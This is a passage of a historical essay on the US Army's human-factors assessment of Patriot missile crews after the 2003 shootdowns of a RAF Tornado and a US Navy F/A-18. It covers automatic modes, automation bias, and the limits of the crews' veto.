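# The US Army's human-factors assessment of Patriot crews after the 2003 friendly-fire shootdowns

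## Patriot, its crew and its two operating modes

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based weapon against aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft. They shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. The military calls a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces fratricide. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, Texas, asked Army psychologists to find out what had gone wrong between the crews and their largely automated weapon, and how the Army could prevent it from happening again.

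The request went to the Army Research Laboratory, which has a directorate that studies soldiers and their equipment. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist, led the assessment. He had been an air defense officer in the early 1970s and had worked on Patriot since the end of that decade. Much of the public record on the crews comes from Hawley and a few colleagues, because the Army's investigation reports remain secret.

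Sources differ on how to count the engagements. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, calls all 11 ballistic missile engagements. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, counted nine ballistic missiles and listed the two firings at aircraft separately. US Central Command gave Boese the same figure in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, saying that Patriot units destroyed nine Iraqi missiles and did not fire at six more because of where they were going to land. Hawley's looser wording is understandable, because in both shootdowns the system had reported an attacking missile rather than an aircraft. In a separate laboratory report, Hawley puts the fratricides at 18 percent of engagements, a rate based on very few cases.

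The Board also lists a third fratricide incident, in which the Patriot unit was the target. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student presentation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that on 25 March the pilot of an American F-16 found a Patriot radar beam on the aircraft and fired a missile at the radar. Nobody was hurt.

### The system and the people in it

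Patriot stands for "Phased Array Tracking Radar to Intercept on Target". The Army first built it to shoot down aircraft and from the late 1980s adapted it to shoot down ballistic missiles as well. CSIS's *Patriot*, a reference page from a Washington research institute, lists 18 countries that own the system or have agreed to buy it, and puts the number of soldiers needed to run one battery at about 90.

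A battery, the basic fighting unit, has a radar, a control van, a generator truck, a set of antenna masts and up to eight launchers. The radar steers its beam electronically across one sector of sky instead of rotating, and the same radar searches for targets, tracks them and helps guide the missiles. In 2003 the launchers carried two kinds of interceptor, and most of those fired were the older PAC-2. The PAC-2 explodes close to its target, while the smaller PAC-3, first used in combat that year, destroys its target by hitting it.

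The Engagement Control Station is the only station in a Patriot battery that is staffed during an air battle. It is a truck-mounted shelter with two consoles and a communications post. The tactical control officer sits at one console, approves targets and confirms that the rules of engagement allow a shot. The tactical control assistant, an enlisted soldier, sits at the other, helps sort out the tracks and carries out the launch commands. A third soldier handles communications.

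The battalion, one level up, coordinates up to six batteries from its own van, the Information and Coordination Central. *Patriot Air Defense System*, a U.S. Army handbook chapter, places two people at the van's consoles, the tactical director and an assistant, with a panel between them that displays the status of every battery. The tactical director directs the battalion's air battle and passes orders down to the battery vans. The chain continues above the battalion to an Army brigade and an Air Force authority that controls who may fire at what. Despite this chain, the Defense Science Board found that a battery in Iraq could be "very much alone", with the battalion as its closest link, and that in some cases even that link was weak.

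### One engagement from detection to abort

An engagement starts when the radar picks up an object and the computer opens a track for it. The track records the object's position, course and assigned class.

The computer uses the radar data to classify the object, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters such as Patriot's own. For a ballistic missile, it also predicts the point of impact.

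The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) lists six possible identities for an aircraft, including "true friend", "assumed friend", "unknown" and "hostile". Part of the evidence comes from "identification friend or foe", a coded radio challenge that equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. A friendly aircraft with faulty equipment does not answer, so a missing answer is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile. The Defense Science Board judged that the identification equipment performed very poorly in 2003.

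The computer displays its conclusions to the crew as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review's account of the shootdowns. Bertuccelli writes that the icons are green for friendly, amber for unknown and red for hostile. A crew that doubts an icon can call up the track's flight history or ask for outside help, for instance from a radar plane.

The next step is deciding whether to engage. In Hawley's outline of the cycle, people bring to this decision outside information, the wider context of the battle, and the rules of engagement, which the radar cannot supply. If the engagement goes ahead, the computer in the van sends a launch command to one of the launchers, and the radar picks up the departing missile and opens a data link to it. A PAC-2 flies on commands from the ground until it nears the target. It then picks up the radar energy that the target reflects and relays its measurements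 to the van, where the computer works out the final corrections. A PAC-3 switches on its own radar seeker for the last stretch. An operator can abort the missile at any point until impact.

Bertuccelli allows about 20 seconds for detection, 10 to 60 seconds for the crew to verify and identify the target, and another 20 seconds to select a launcher and load data into the missile, for a total of 50 to 100 seconds before launch. The same presentation gives the Iraqi Al Samoud missile a total flight time of three to four minutes. These figures are a student's estimates from open sources.

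### Semi-automatic and automatic mode

Patriot's operating mode determines what happens at the decision step. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot recommends a shot and fires only if an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, Patriot fires on any target it has classified as hostile unless an operator stops it.

Patriot has had both modes since it was fielded. Under the U.S. Army's 1987 manual, a unit's standing procedures determine which mode it uses, and operators in automatic mode monitor engagements and can override them. The manual also mentions a separate setting for identification, which can be automatic or manual. A crew in semi-automatic mode might therefore control the launch decision but still approve shots based on identities that only the computer had assigned.

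CSIS describes Patriot engagements as nearly autonomous, with a human needed only for the final launch decision. This fits semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode Patriot can launch without anyone acting. Hawley sees a sharp jump between the two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot gives its operators somewhat more computer support than its predecessor, Hawk, and they remain "in the loop", meaning that the process cannot finish without them. Automatic mode is mostly all-or-none, with few points at which operators can influence the computer's engagement logic short of stopping it. Army doctrine describes the two modes and the override, but the judgment that automatic mode leaves operators so few options is Hawley's, based on long experience with the system.

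Hawley writes that the batteries involved in the F/A-18 shootdown were in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode". The name suggests that the setting applied to only one class of target. If so, a wrong classification could move a track from the group that needed a human's consent into the group that did not.

A crew would choose automatic mode mostly because of ballistic missiles, which arrive within minutes. Hawley, who does not favor the mode, accepts that engaging them is too complex and too rushed for people to take a direct part. In a saturation attack, when many missiles arrive together, operators who insist on approving each shot may fall behind. The possible casualties are another reason to use the mode. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) calls these missiles "perhaps the most alarming air threat" from regional powers and says several of those powers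 have chemical weapons. In 2003 the coalition planned its intercepts with chemical warheads in mind. Bertuccelli describes the tradeoff as a crew might see it, in which a missile that gets through could kill thousands of people and a mistaken launch fewer than ten.

Patriot's orders in Iraq were consistent with that reasoning. According to the Defense Science Board, the system was assigned to defend against ballistic missiles and to protect itself from anti-radiation missiles, but had no assigned role against aircraft. Its operating protocol was "largely automatic", a design the Board thought right for heavy missile attacks. No such attack came, and over 30 days there were only nine enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition sorties. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, even a very rare misclassification had many chances to occur.

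### Where the modes sit on a scale of automation

The engineer Thomas Sheridan proposed ten levels of automation, whereas people tend to describe a machine as either manual or automatic. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) adapted his scale for Army readers in *The Human Side of Automation*. A shortened version follows.

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The operator does everything without help |
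| 2 | The computer offers a full set of possible actions |
| 3 | The computer narrows the set to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests one action |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the operator vetoes within a limited time |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the operator |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the operator only on request |
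| 9 | The computer acts, and its program determines whether the operator hears of it |
| 10 | The computer acts alone and ignores the operator |

On the scale that Hawley and colleagues print, semi-automatic mode is at about level 5 and automatic mode at about level 6. This placement is an interpretation, because they discuss Patriot's modes but do not match them to levels on the scale. Bertuccelli comes close to doing so by applying two terms from the research literature, "management by consent" for semi-automatic mode and "management by exception" for automatic mode.

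The two modes don't match levels 5 and 6 exactly. In the 1987 manual, operators in semi-automatic mode select targets themselves from those the system has processed, which is closer to level 3 or 4. In automatic mode, an operator can also abort a missile after launch, and the scale has no level for a veto after the computer has acted. Levels 5 and 6 still capture the difference that matters here, which is whether the system needs someone's approval to fire or fires unless someone stops it.

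Hawley and colleagues borrow another distinction from Sheridan, between sharing control, where people and a computer handle different parts of a job at the same time, and trading control, where one takes over from the other. A Patriot operator who switches to automatic mode for a ballistic missile is trading control to the computer, and the hard part is deciding when to hand it over and when to take it back.

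### Supervisory control, automation bias and situation awareness

Three terms from psychology and engineering run through everything Hawley's team wrote about the crews.

In supervisory control, a computer runs a process while a person monitors it and intervenes when needed. Sheridan developed the idea from long-range space flight. Radio signals take so long to reach a distant craft that controllers on the ground cannot steer it moment by moment, so they send it goals, let the onboard computer handle the movements, and watch the results. A Patriot crew in automatic mode has a similar relationship to its missiles, although the obstacle is the target's speed rather than signal delay. For *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers, trainers and evaluators on behalf of another Army research institute.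 They stress that, besides the firing decision, the operator's job includes setting the system up for the mission, reading its data correctly and adjusting it as conditions change.

Automation bias is unwarranted reliance on an automated system's output, with too little checking. For example, a tactical control officer shows this bias if an icon turns red and the officer approves the shot without looking at the track's flight history, which would have shown a plane returning from a mission. Reliance can also be warranted, as when crews accepted the computer's correct classification of the nine Iraqi missiles. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* applies the term to the Patriot crews of 2003. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concludes that interface design can contribute to the bias even in highly trained pilots.

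Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. An operator with good situation awareness notices a fast track descending towards the battery, understands that it is a friendly jet returning to base, and expects it to pass overhead in the next minute. Without that awareness, the operator sees only a fast object coming closer. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army called it critical to maintain situation awareness of all air tracks, friendly and enemy, and acknowledged that some of the necessary skills had declined among tactical control officers.

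In practice the three are hard to separate. To overrule the computer sensibly, an operator needs a picture of the air battle that does not come entirely from the computer. Hawley and colleagues warn that badly implemented automation makes this picture harder to maintain, because it takes away the moment-to-moment work through which operators used to build it.

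## How the Army came to trust automatic mode, from the 1970s to 2003

### Logic from a nuclear defense

In the 1970s, before Patriot, the Army introduced a command system called Missile Minder, whose computer recommended which unit should fire at which target. Operators could also let it generate the orders for an air battle automatically. Hawley and colleagues treat Patriot as the next step, because its designers moved some of this decision logic into the weapon itself. In its 1987 manual, the Army described Patriot as the country's first "fully automated, software-driven" air defense weapon.

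Semi-automatic mode continued that line of development, but according to Hawley, automatic mode had a different origin. He once asked an engineer at the main contractor where the rules for automatic engagement came from. The engineer said they were adapted from the logic in Safeguard, the first operational American defense against ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. This account rests only on Hawley's memory of the conversation, which he published in 2017.

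Safeguard was nearly autonomous. Once people gave permission to start, its computer ran most of the battle. Hawley thinks this was a reasonable choice for a system meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Few friendly objects fly at that height, so the computer had little to confuse with a warhead. Commanders would also accept almost any risk of a mistaken shot to help stop a nuclear warhead.

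Neither condition held for Patriot. It works in lower airspace, where friendly aircraft, enemy aircraft and missiles may all be present at once, and where a mistaken shot can kill an allied crew. Hawley calls its engagement rules "brittle" here, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Suppose a program treats any fast object on a steep descent as an attacking missile. That rule would nearly always be right at the edge of space. Near an air base, it might also match a friendly fighter returning quickly to base, and the program would have no way to flag the case as unusual. The operators would have to spot it themselves, which takes both time and expertise.

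Hawley worked on a series of development studies between the late 1970s and January 1984, when the first units received Patriot. Some people in the Army wanted automatic to be the normal operating mode. The studies supported the opposite view, at least for fighting conventional aircraft, and the first systems came with guidance not to use automatic mode. The mode stayed in the equipment because Safeguard had made it available and because it might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. A massed air raid would be a likely example. According to the 1987 manual, a full battalion had up to 192 missiles ready to fire, enough to counter "large numbers of attacking enemy aircraft".

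The early prohibition on automatic mode is hard to trace outside Hawley's account. The passage introducing the two modes in the 1987 manual discourages neither and leaves the choice to each unit's standing procedures. Hawley may still be right, since those procedures could have ruled out automatic mode. If they did, only a written rule kept units from using it, because the switch was still on the console.

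### The 1991 Gulf War

The early objection to automatic mode concerned its use against aircraft. Work on a version of Patriot that could also stop ballistic missiles began in earnest in 1984, and from 1988 the Army fielded two upgrades, PAC-1 and PAC-2, with a limited ability to hit short-range ones. Ballistic missiles are faster than aircraft, so the case for using automatic mode against them was much stronger. When Iraq fired Scuds, a crude type of ballistic missile, during the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode and engaged them.

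The engagements looked successful, and the Army treated them that way. By April 1991 scientists were disputing that success, and a year later the physicist Theodore Postol told a House committee that optical evidence indicated high miss rates. In a 2005 report, Hawley and his colleagues described the capability as "dramatically demonstrated", but in 2007 Hawley wrote of a "seeming success".

The Army's belief that Patriot had succeeded against Scuds mattered more for the crews of 2003 than the true hit rate. Automatic mode had apparently done something in combat that people could not do quickly enough by themselves, and the Army chose to keep using it after the war. The Scud engagements were much weaker evidence on whether the computer could tell aircraft from missiles, the concern behind the original guidance, because a system that engages every real missile can still occasionally misidentify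 a friendly jet as one.

Some signs of this problem appeared during the war itself. Hawley mentions several anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, which he attributes to classification and identification errors in automatic mode. He gives no dates, units or numbers, and no Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft in that war. In 2005, Hawley and colleagues had described mistaken engagements as the downside of Patriot's successes in both Gulf wars, "particularly" the second. Hawley's later account is more specific and probably more reliable. If the reports were accurate, the Army had combat evidence by 1991 of the same weakness that would later kill three aircrew, but that evidence was easy to set aside because nobody had been hurt and Patriot had become famous.

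### "Trusting the system without question"

In the following decade, spending and doctrine focused increasingly on defense against ballistic missiles. The Pentagon spent $3 billion between 1991 and 2003 on Patriot's ability to track and destroy them, according to a congressional study cited by Government Executive. The U.S. Army's 1997 manual lists 15 countries that had deployed such missiles and treats Iraq's use of them in 1991 as an indication of how others might use them. Under the manual, commanders were expected to send Patriot units early to any theater where ballistic missiles were a threat, as they had done in Saudi Arabia. Fixed-wing aircraft, according to the manual, "will always be a priority for the Air Force". Patriot units still had to defend against every type of airborne threat, so crews focused on missiles also had to identify aircraft correctly.

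Hawley writes that the Army left the 1991 war "very full of itself" about Patriot, and that this led to complacency and then to unwarranted reliance on automatic mode. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes the resulting culture most fully. MANPRINT is the Army's program for considering soldiers' abilities, numbers and training when it designs equipment. Hawley writes that the culture prized "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Patriot's users also continued to believe that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile.

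Hawley puts that phrase in quotation marks but names no source. A note in the same report explains that several unattributed quotations come from the Army's classified investigations of the 2003 shootdowns, so the words may be the investigators' own. That would make them stronger evidence than one psychologist's summary, but readers without access to the classified reports cannot check whether they are.

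The first two parts of the phrase are sensible advice for a crew with little time to stop a ballistic missile, but poor advice when the computer may have misread the track and the crew needs time to check. The third part removes the reason to check. During the same years, the Army shortened operator training and let its crews become less experienced, which left them less able to challenge the computer even when they had doubts.

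According to Hawley, Patriot's developers and users "edged into" the situation over 25 years, not through any single decision. Each upgrade gave the computer a little more to do and moved the crew further into a supervisory role, but training, procedures and staffing did not change to match. This drift may help explain how the Army came to rely on a mode that its first guidance had told units to avoid, apparently without ever returning to the question about aircraft that the early studies had raised.

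Other sources support parts of this picture. Armed Forces Journal reports that Major General Vane, who requested the 2004 assessment, was worried about the crews' "unwarranted trust in automation." SpaceNews, reporting on the Defense Science Board's public summary, wrote that Patriot units in Iraq had given the system too much autonomy and that operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets. The Board's finding concerns how the Army used Patriot in 2003, but the evidence for what people had come to believe in the 1990s comes mostly from Hawley.

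Officials still expressed confidence in Patriot after the shootdowns. On 9 April 2003, a week after the loss of the F/A-18, Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, director of the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency, told a Senate panel that Patriot's overall performance had been "very good". The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reported that Kadish said the agency was well along in demonstrating the system's reliability but acknowledged there could be lingering problems. He was judging Patriot mainly on missile defense, where its record was good.

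### Errors the tests had already shown

Hawley writes that a series of operational tests before the 2003 war had shown that Patriot's automated engagement logic was prone to misclassifying tracks. In such tests, soldiers try out a system under realistic conditions. He gives no dates or error rates, so readers cannot tell how often the error occurred or how closely the test cases resembled the two shootdowns.

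Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon director of operational testing who was not on Hawley's team, remembered related trouble. He told Government Executive in 2003 that tests involving several military services had, as far back as the early 1990s, found communications problems when air defense systems tried to tell friend from foe. Fixing them, he said, "clearly was not a priority" in developing the equipment. His remarks do not confirm the misclassified tracks that concern Hawley, because they are about errors in identifying whose aircraft the radar has found, not whether the object is an aircraft at all. But they make it more believable that testers reported problems and that developers gave them little attention.

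According to Hawley, the developers responded to the test results by looking for technical fixes, such as more artificial intelligence and ways to recognize an aircraft that sends no identifying signal. The resulting software upgrades did not fully solve the problem. Meanwhile, the people responsible for the system assumed that operators would catch the remaining errors, but no test established whether operators could. Such a test would have needed realistic misclassified tracks, crews with ordinary training, and a count of the errors they noticed in time.

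The assumption was especially weak because most operators did not know what they were supposed to catch. According to Hawley, information about the errors did not reach training courses, tactics or units' standing procedures. He is less certain whether anyone told the units at all, writing that users either did not hear of the problem or heard of it and did little. The gap in the standing procedures was serious because these procedures determined whether a crew used automatic mode, and units were making that choice without the most relevant facts.

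The way the Army handled test results may have contributed. When a test revealed an equipment fault, the program manager had to produce a plan to correct it, and an independent evaluator tracked progress. Hawley found no equivalent for faults in training or procedures. The evaluator could notify the commands responsible for training but could not require a reply. Hawley observed this arrangement during a 2006 test and does not show that the same rules applied throughout the 1990s. If they did, developers who relabeled a misclassification problem as one for operators to handle would have removed the deadlines for fixing it. Hawley later reviewed 20 years of MANPRINT documents and found the same habit of attributing such problems to training and then not fixing them.

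By Hawley's account, the developers knew of a fault and expected the crews to make up for it, but the crews had learned to believe it did not exist.

### The warnings of 1992 and 1994

In 1992, soon after the Gulf War, Hawley was working at Fort Bliss on a project about automation in air defense command posts. He read the research on how people perform alongside automated systems and concluded that the Army was heading for trouble if it kept using Patriot in automatic mode. He discussed this several times with the people developing the system and its training, but "got nowhere". To focus those discussions, he wrote a paper that summarized the research and applied it to air defense. He did not publish it at the time, and the Army did not change its practice.

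The paper resurfaced in 2004, when Hawley gave a copy to the senior officer who had led the Army's inquiry into the shootdowns. A few days later, Hawley saw it on the desk of a warrant officer, one of the inquiry's lead technical specialists. The warrant officer asked whether Hawley had really written it in 1992, then said it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the 2003 war.

This is an impressive endorsement, but the only public source for it is Hawley's own recollection, published some 13 years after the conversation. The warrant officer was also reading the paper after the shootdowns, when it is easy to notice the warnings that came true and overlook the rest. The 1992 text has not been published in its original form. Hawley describes it as the first version of the 2005 report he wrote with colleagues, which has the same title, but the report can't be used to establish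 what he knew in 1992. About a third of its references date from after that year, and it discusses the findings of the 2003 investigations. One passage fits the shootdowns especially well, a warning that operators who believe a system is infallible skip checks they ought to make, but it cites a 1996 study as support.

Hawley wrote the short research note *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (1994) while working for a contractor in El Paso. The Army Research Institute, the Army's behavioral research organization, had hired the contractor to build a simulator that would run on an ordinary personal computer and let researchers try out different divisions of work between operators and machine in a simplified air battle. The first version was ready in January 1993, but the contract ended for lack of money before the team could complete the third. The planned experiments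 with soldiers, which might have turned a general concern into measurements from air defense, never took place.

In the note, Hawley sorts the human problems of badly designed automation into two groups. The first is loss of situation awareness, which makes operators slower to notice a problem and decide what to do about it. He says this effect is often clearest during critical events and when the pace is high. The second is skill decay, in which people who rarely do a task by hand can no longer do it properly when they have to step in. The 2005 report has the same two groups, so the 1992 paper very likely had them too.

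He also criticized the military's tendency to train people for automated systems much as it had for manual ones. He repeated the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's concern that the current generation of automated systems might be "riding on the skills" of former manual operators. Later operators would never have had the chance to learn those skills.

Hawley criticized Patriot's semi-automatic mode, which is supposed to keep people in charge. Operators in this mode had to make a number of keyboard entries and switch actions in response to the machine's decisions. Hawley compared this to an older practice of making operators write regular log entries to keep them alert. Designers found that people could fill in a log without thinking about what they wrote. The required actions in Patriot gave decision makers the impression that operators had a meaningful role, but Hawley doubted it. He wrote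 that positive control implies "considerably more than perfunctory participation". Army researchers use that term, or "positive human control", for firing decisions that rest on conscious judgment rather than passive acceptance of the machine's advice. His argument is a reason to doubt that switching Patriot back to semi-automatic mode would be enough to restore human judgment.

As a possible remedy, Hawley proposed letting crews set the degree of automation anywhere between Patriot's two modes. Patriot already applied rules, but most were fixed in the software, where operators could not see them. In his design, operators would choose which rules the computer applied and which decisions they made themselves. For instance, a crew could identify some tracks almost manually and let the computer engage them once they had identified them.

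He acknowledged there was no evidence that operators would choose their level of automation sensibly, and he cited two recent studies that gave reasons for caution. In one, which simulated an air defense task, an intelligent display helped operators concentrate on the most urgent tracks, but they handled less critical, though still important, situations worse than operators without it. According to the other, people easily lose track of which mode an automated system is in. By Hawley's account, something similar later happened in the F/A-18 shootdown, when an officer at the battalion post either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in an automatic mode.

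The rest of the note has much less to do with the events of 2003. It does not mention misclassified tracks, friendly fire, or crews trusting the computer too much. It also does not advise the Army to stop using automatic mode, although Hawley remembers that advice as the core of his argument in 1992. Instead, he calls automation essential to future air defense because there is too little time to make decisions without it. He even considers the possibility that a good expert system, a program that applies stored expert rules, might let relatively unskilled operators perform satisfactorily after much less training, provided that more skilled people at higher command posts took over the complex decisions.

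Few people can have taken the note as a warning. The Army Research Institute sent it only to the Defense Technical Information Center, the Pentagon's archive for technical reports, and anyone else had to order it from there or from the government's public technical information service. The note was mainly a plan for a simulator, with the criticism of Patriot near the end. Hawley and two colleagues had also published a paper on automation and supervisory control in the proceedings of a 1993 military research symposium, so specialists could read about their general concerns. The evidence for the more pointed advice about automatic mode is still Hawley's memory of the unsuccessful conversations at Fort Bliss.

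Hawley's memory is not exact in every detail. He recalls that the project ended in late 1992 and that he moved on to other work, but the 1994 note covers the second year of a closely related project at Fort Bliss, from October 1992 to September 1993. He may be remembering the end of the first year, or a different contract. Such a small error after a quarter of a century does not discredit his account, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact wording of a remark he heard in 2004.

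In 1994 Hawley described how a crew could fail to step in when the computer went wrong, and why its formal consent might mean little. His note does not mention the specific fault the crew would need to catch, a friendly aircraft shown on the screen as an attacking missile. The note therefore does not support the phrase "predicted everything" in the 2017 essay, although the lost 1992 version may have gone further. It fits better with a more modest claim Hawley makes in the same essay, that specialists in his field can predict what kinds of errors people will make with a system but are very weak at predicting when or how many.

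## The two shootdowns of 2003 and what the crews' veto amounted to

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait saw a friendly aircraft shown on their screen as an attacking missile, the kind of error that operators were supposed to catch. The main evidence on this incident comes from the Royal Air Force inquiry rather than from Hawley's team, and the best public account is the inquiry's short summary, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The British board worked in parallel with the US Army's investigators and had witness statements from both countries, the wreckage and the aircraft's data recorder.

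### The Tornado

The crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile flying directly toward the battery. The object was a Tornado GR4A, the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base. It was at 17,938 feet and had just begun to descend.

Patriot's computer recognized hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to the coded friend-or-foe challenge. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The British board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

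The Tornado sent no reply because its identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The navigator had checked the switches and had no reason to suspect a fault. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted set of codes, but nobody had loaded them into the battery's equipment. A power failure might have prevented that reply too, but the board still concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely.

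The crew therefore had little basis for questioning the symbol. The battery challenged the track and got no answer, but a missing answer was already one of the computer's criteria for the label, so the check provided no independent evidence. Better evidence would have had to come from outside the van. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and the crew could reach its battalion only through a radio relay at a neighboring battery. The board believed that with a wider picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft whose identification equipment had failed.

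Sources disagree about how long the crew had. The British board put it at about one minute, and FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, at less than one minute. Hawley says it was under 10 seconds. He mentions this in passing, as an example of how quickly crews must decide about ballistic missiles, although the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The figures may measure different things, such as the whole time the crew could have acted and the part left for the decision itself, but neither Hawley nor the board explains what its figure covers. The British figure deserves more weight because it comes from an inquiry into this specific shootdown.

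The battery's main task was to protect ground troops from missiles, but the rules of engagement also allowed it to fire in self-defense at an anti-radiation missile. The computer's label therefore determined both what the crew believed it was facing and whether it had permission to shoot. The crew fired, and the missile killed both people in the Tornado instantly.

US Central Command's investigators concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and the rules of engagement, and found no negligence (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules but criticized the rules as too weak to keep a crew from shooting at a friendly aircraft in self-defense.

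The board also found that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting meant holding fire while what looked like a missile headed for the crew's own radar, and it went against their training. Patriot crews train, the board wrote, to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Hawley later quoted almost the same words without a source, so part of his description of Patriot's culture has public support from a British inquiry, though the board's wording does not include his final phrase, "without question".

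### Which mode the Tornado crew was using

In semi-automatic mode, the crew would have approved a wrong recommendation. Crews that approve too readily need better information and more reason to doubt. In automatic mode, the crew would have failed to stop a shot that the computer was already set to fire, and preventing that requires above all a warning and the time to act on it.

The Ministry of Defence never names the firing mode, but its wording suggests that someone in the van acted. It says that "the Patriot crew launched the missile", that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage, and that a delay in firing would probably have saved the aircraft. That would be odd wording for a launch that needed no one's approval. US Central Command's investigators also wrote that the crew "fired".

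Other evidence points toward automatic mode. The Defense Science Board described Patriot's operating protocol in Iraq as largely automatic. Hawley writes that a change of practice after the Tornado's loss allowed the system to "remain in automatic engagement mode", which implies that at least some units were already using that mode.

Both can be true if the Tornado battery was in the mode that Hawley names for the batteries in the later F/A-18 incident. That mode applied to ballistic missiles, so the battery could have launched automatically at a ballistic missile but still needed the crew's consent to fire at an anti-radiation missile. This is an inference from the mode's name. Hawley's team read documents from the boards of inquiry, but he does not say which mode the Tornado crew was in.

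The word "autonomous" has made the question more confusing. The British board lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the contributing factors, and FlightGlobal wrote that the battery was in "autonomous mode". Both meant that the battery was working without its normal links to the battalion, not that the missile launched without a human decision.

In the first shootdown, the Patriot crew most likely approved the shot at the Tornado. If so, a rule requiring human approval for every launch would not have prevented the shootdown.

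### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, Patriot units improvised a pause between the computer's output and the launch by putting their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Hawley has given two accounts of how this practice began. In his 2017 essay, he writes that commanders decided on it after the first shootdown, apparently because they wanted a "second look". In his earlier article for Armed Forces Journal, he wrote that it became standard in some units after both shootdowns, and that it was the crews who wanted the second look. Only the 2017 timing fits his account of the F/A-18 shootdown, because the launchers were already on standby that day.

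As Hawley reconstructs it, the sequence on 2 April began when the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at the battalion post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare for a possible engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the computer already had a track it had classified as one. Only the launchers' standby status was preventing a launch, and when the order took them out of standby, the first available launcher fired.

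The interceptor was a PAC-3. There was no ballistic missile for its radar seeker to find, but an F/A-18 was flying nearby, and the PAC-3 hit it and killed the pilot. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what the interceptor had hit.

No public equivalent of the British summary exists for this incident, so these details come only from Hawley, whose accounts are not fully consistent. In 2007 and 2011 he wrote that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. By 2017 he was describing a false track with no object behind it. The difference affects what an alert operator could have done. If the radar had been tracking the jet, its speed, height and flight history might have shown the operator that it was an aircraft. With a false track, the operator would have had to suspect that nothing was there. The 2017 version explains more, including why a missile fired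 at a ballistic target hit an airplane, but Hawley does not comment on the change.

The standby workaround left the automatic logic unchanged and relied on everyone remembering the new arrangement. Crews naturally ready their launchers when a threat appears, but with the launchers in standby, this step also gave consent to fire. Nothing in Hawley's account suggests that the equipment warned the director of this. The Army later added Weapon Safe, a control that has the same effect as standby but requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a track. In Armed Forces Journal, Hawley calls this a step back from fully automated engagement. He says it avoids the "downside" of standby but doesn't specify what that was, though the F/A-18 sequence illustrates one well.

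### The recommended reprimand

An Army board of inquiry recommended that the tactical director receive a general officer reprimand, a formal censure from a general, for failing to terminate the engagement. The board found that enough evidence was available after the launch to justify an abort.

Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and called the board's finding "an obvious example of hindsight bias". Hindsight bias is people's tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it. An investigator who knows that the track was false is likely to read oddities in the data as signs of it. The director had only the short flight time of a missile to notice those oddities among everything else on the console.

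To abort in time, the director would have had to notice that an order not meant as a launch order had caused a launch, work out why, doubt a track the system was reporting as a ballistic missile, and get a new order to the battery. If the track had been a real ballistic missile, aborting would have let it through.

Hawley also argues that the crews in both incidents did what they had learned to do, and that the command climate reinforced it. This argument is about blame and could be correct even if the evidence was as clear as the board believed. Neither point shows that the board misread the data. The Army has kept the board's report secret, and Hawley does not describe the evidence the board relied on or say whether the director received the reprimand.

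This outcome seems odd compared with the finding on the Tornado. The crew that probably chose to fire had followed the rules, and investigators found no negligence. The director, who by Hawley's account had not intended to fire, faced punishment for failing to stop the missile. The Army board expected a competent officer to be able to use the veto, but Hawley's team had a body of research suggesting that people often cannot.

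### Why authority to stop a shot gave little control

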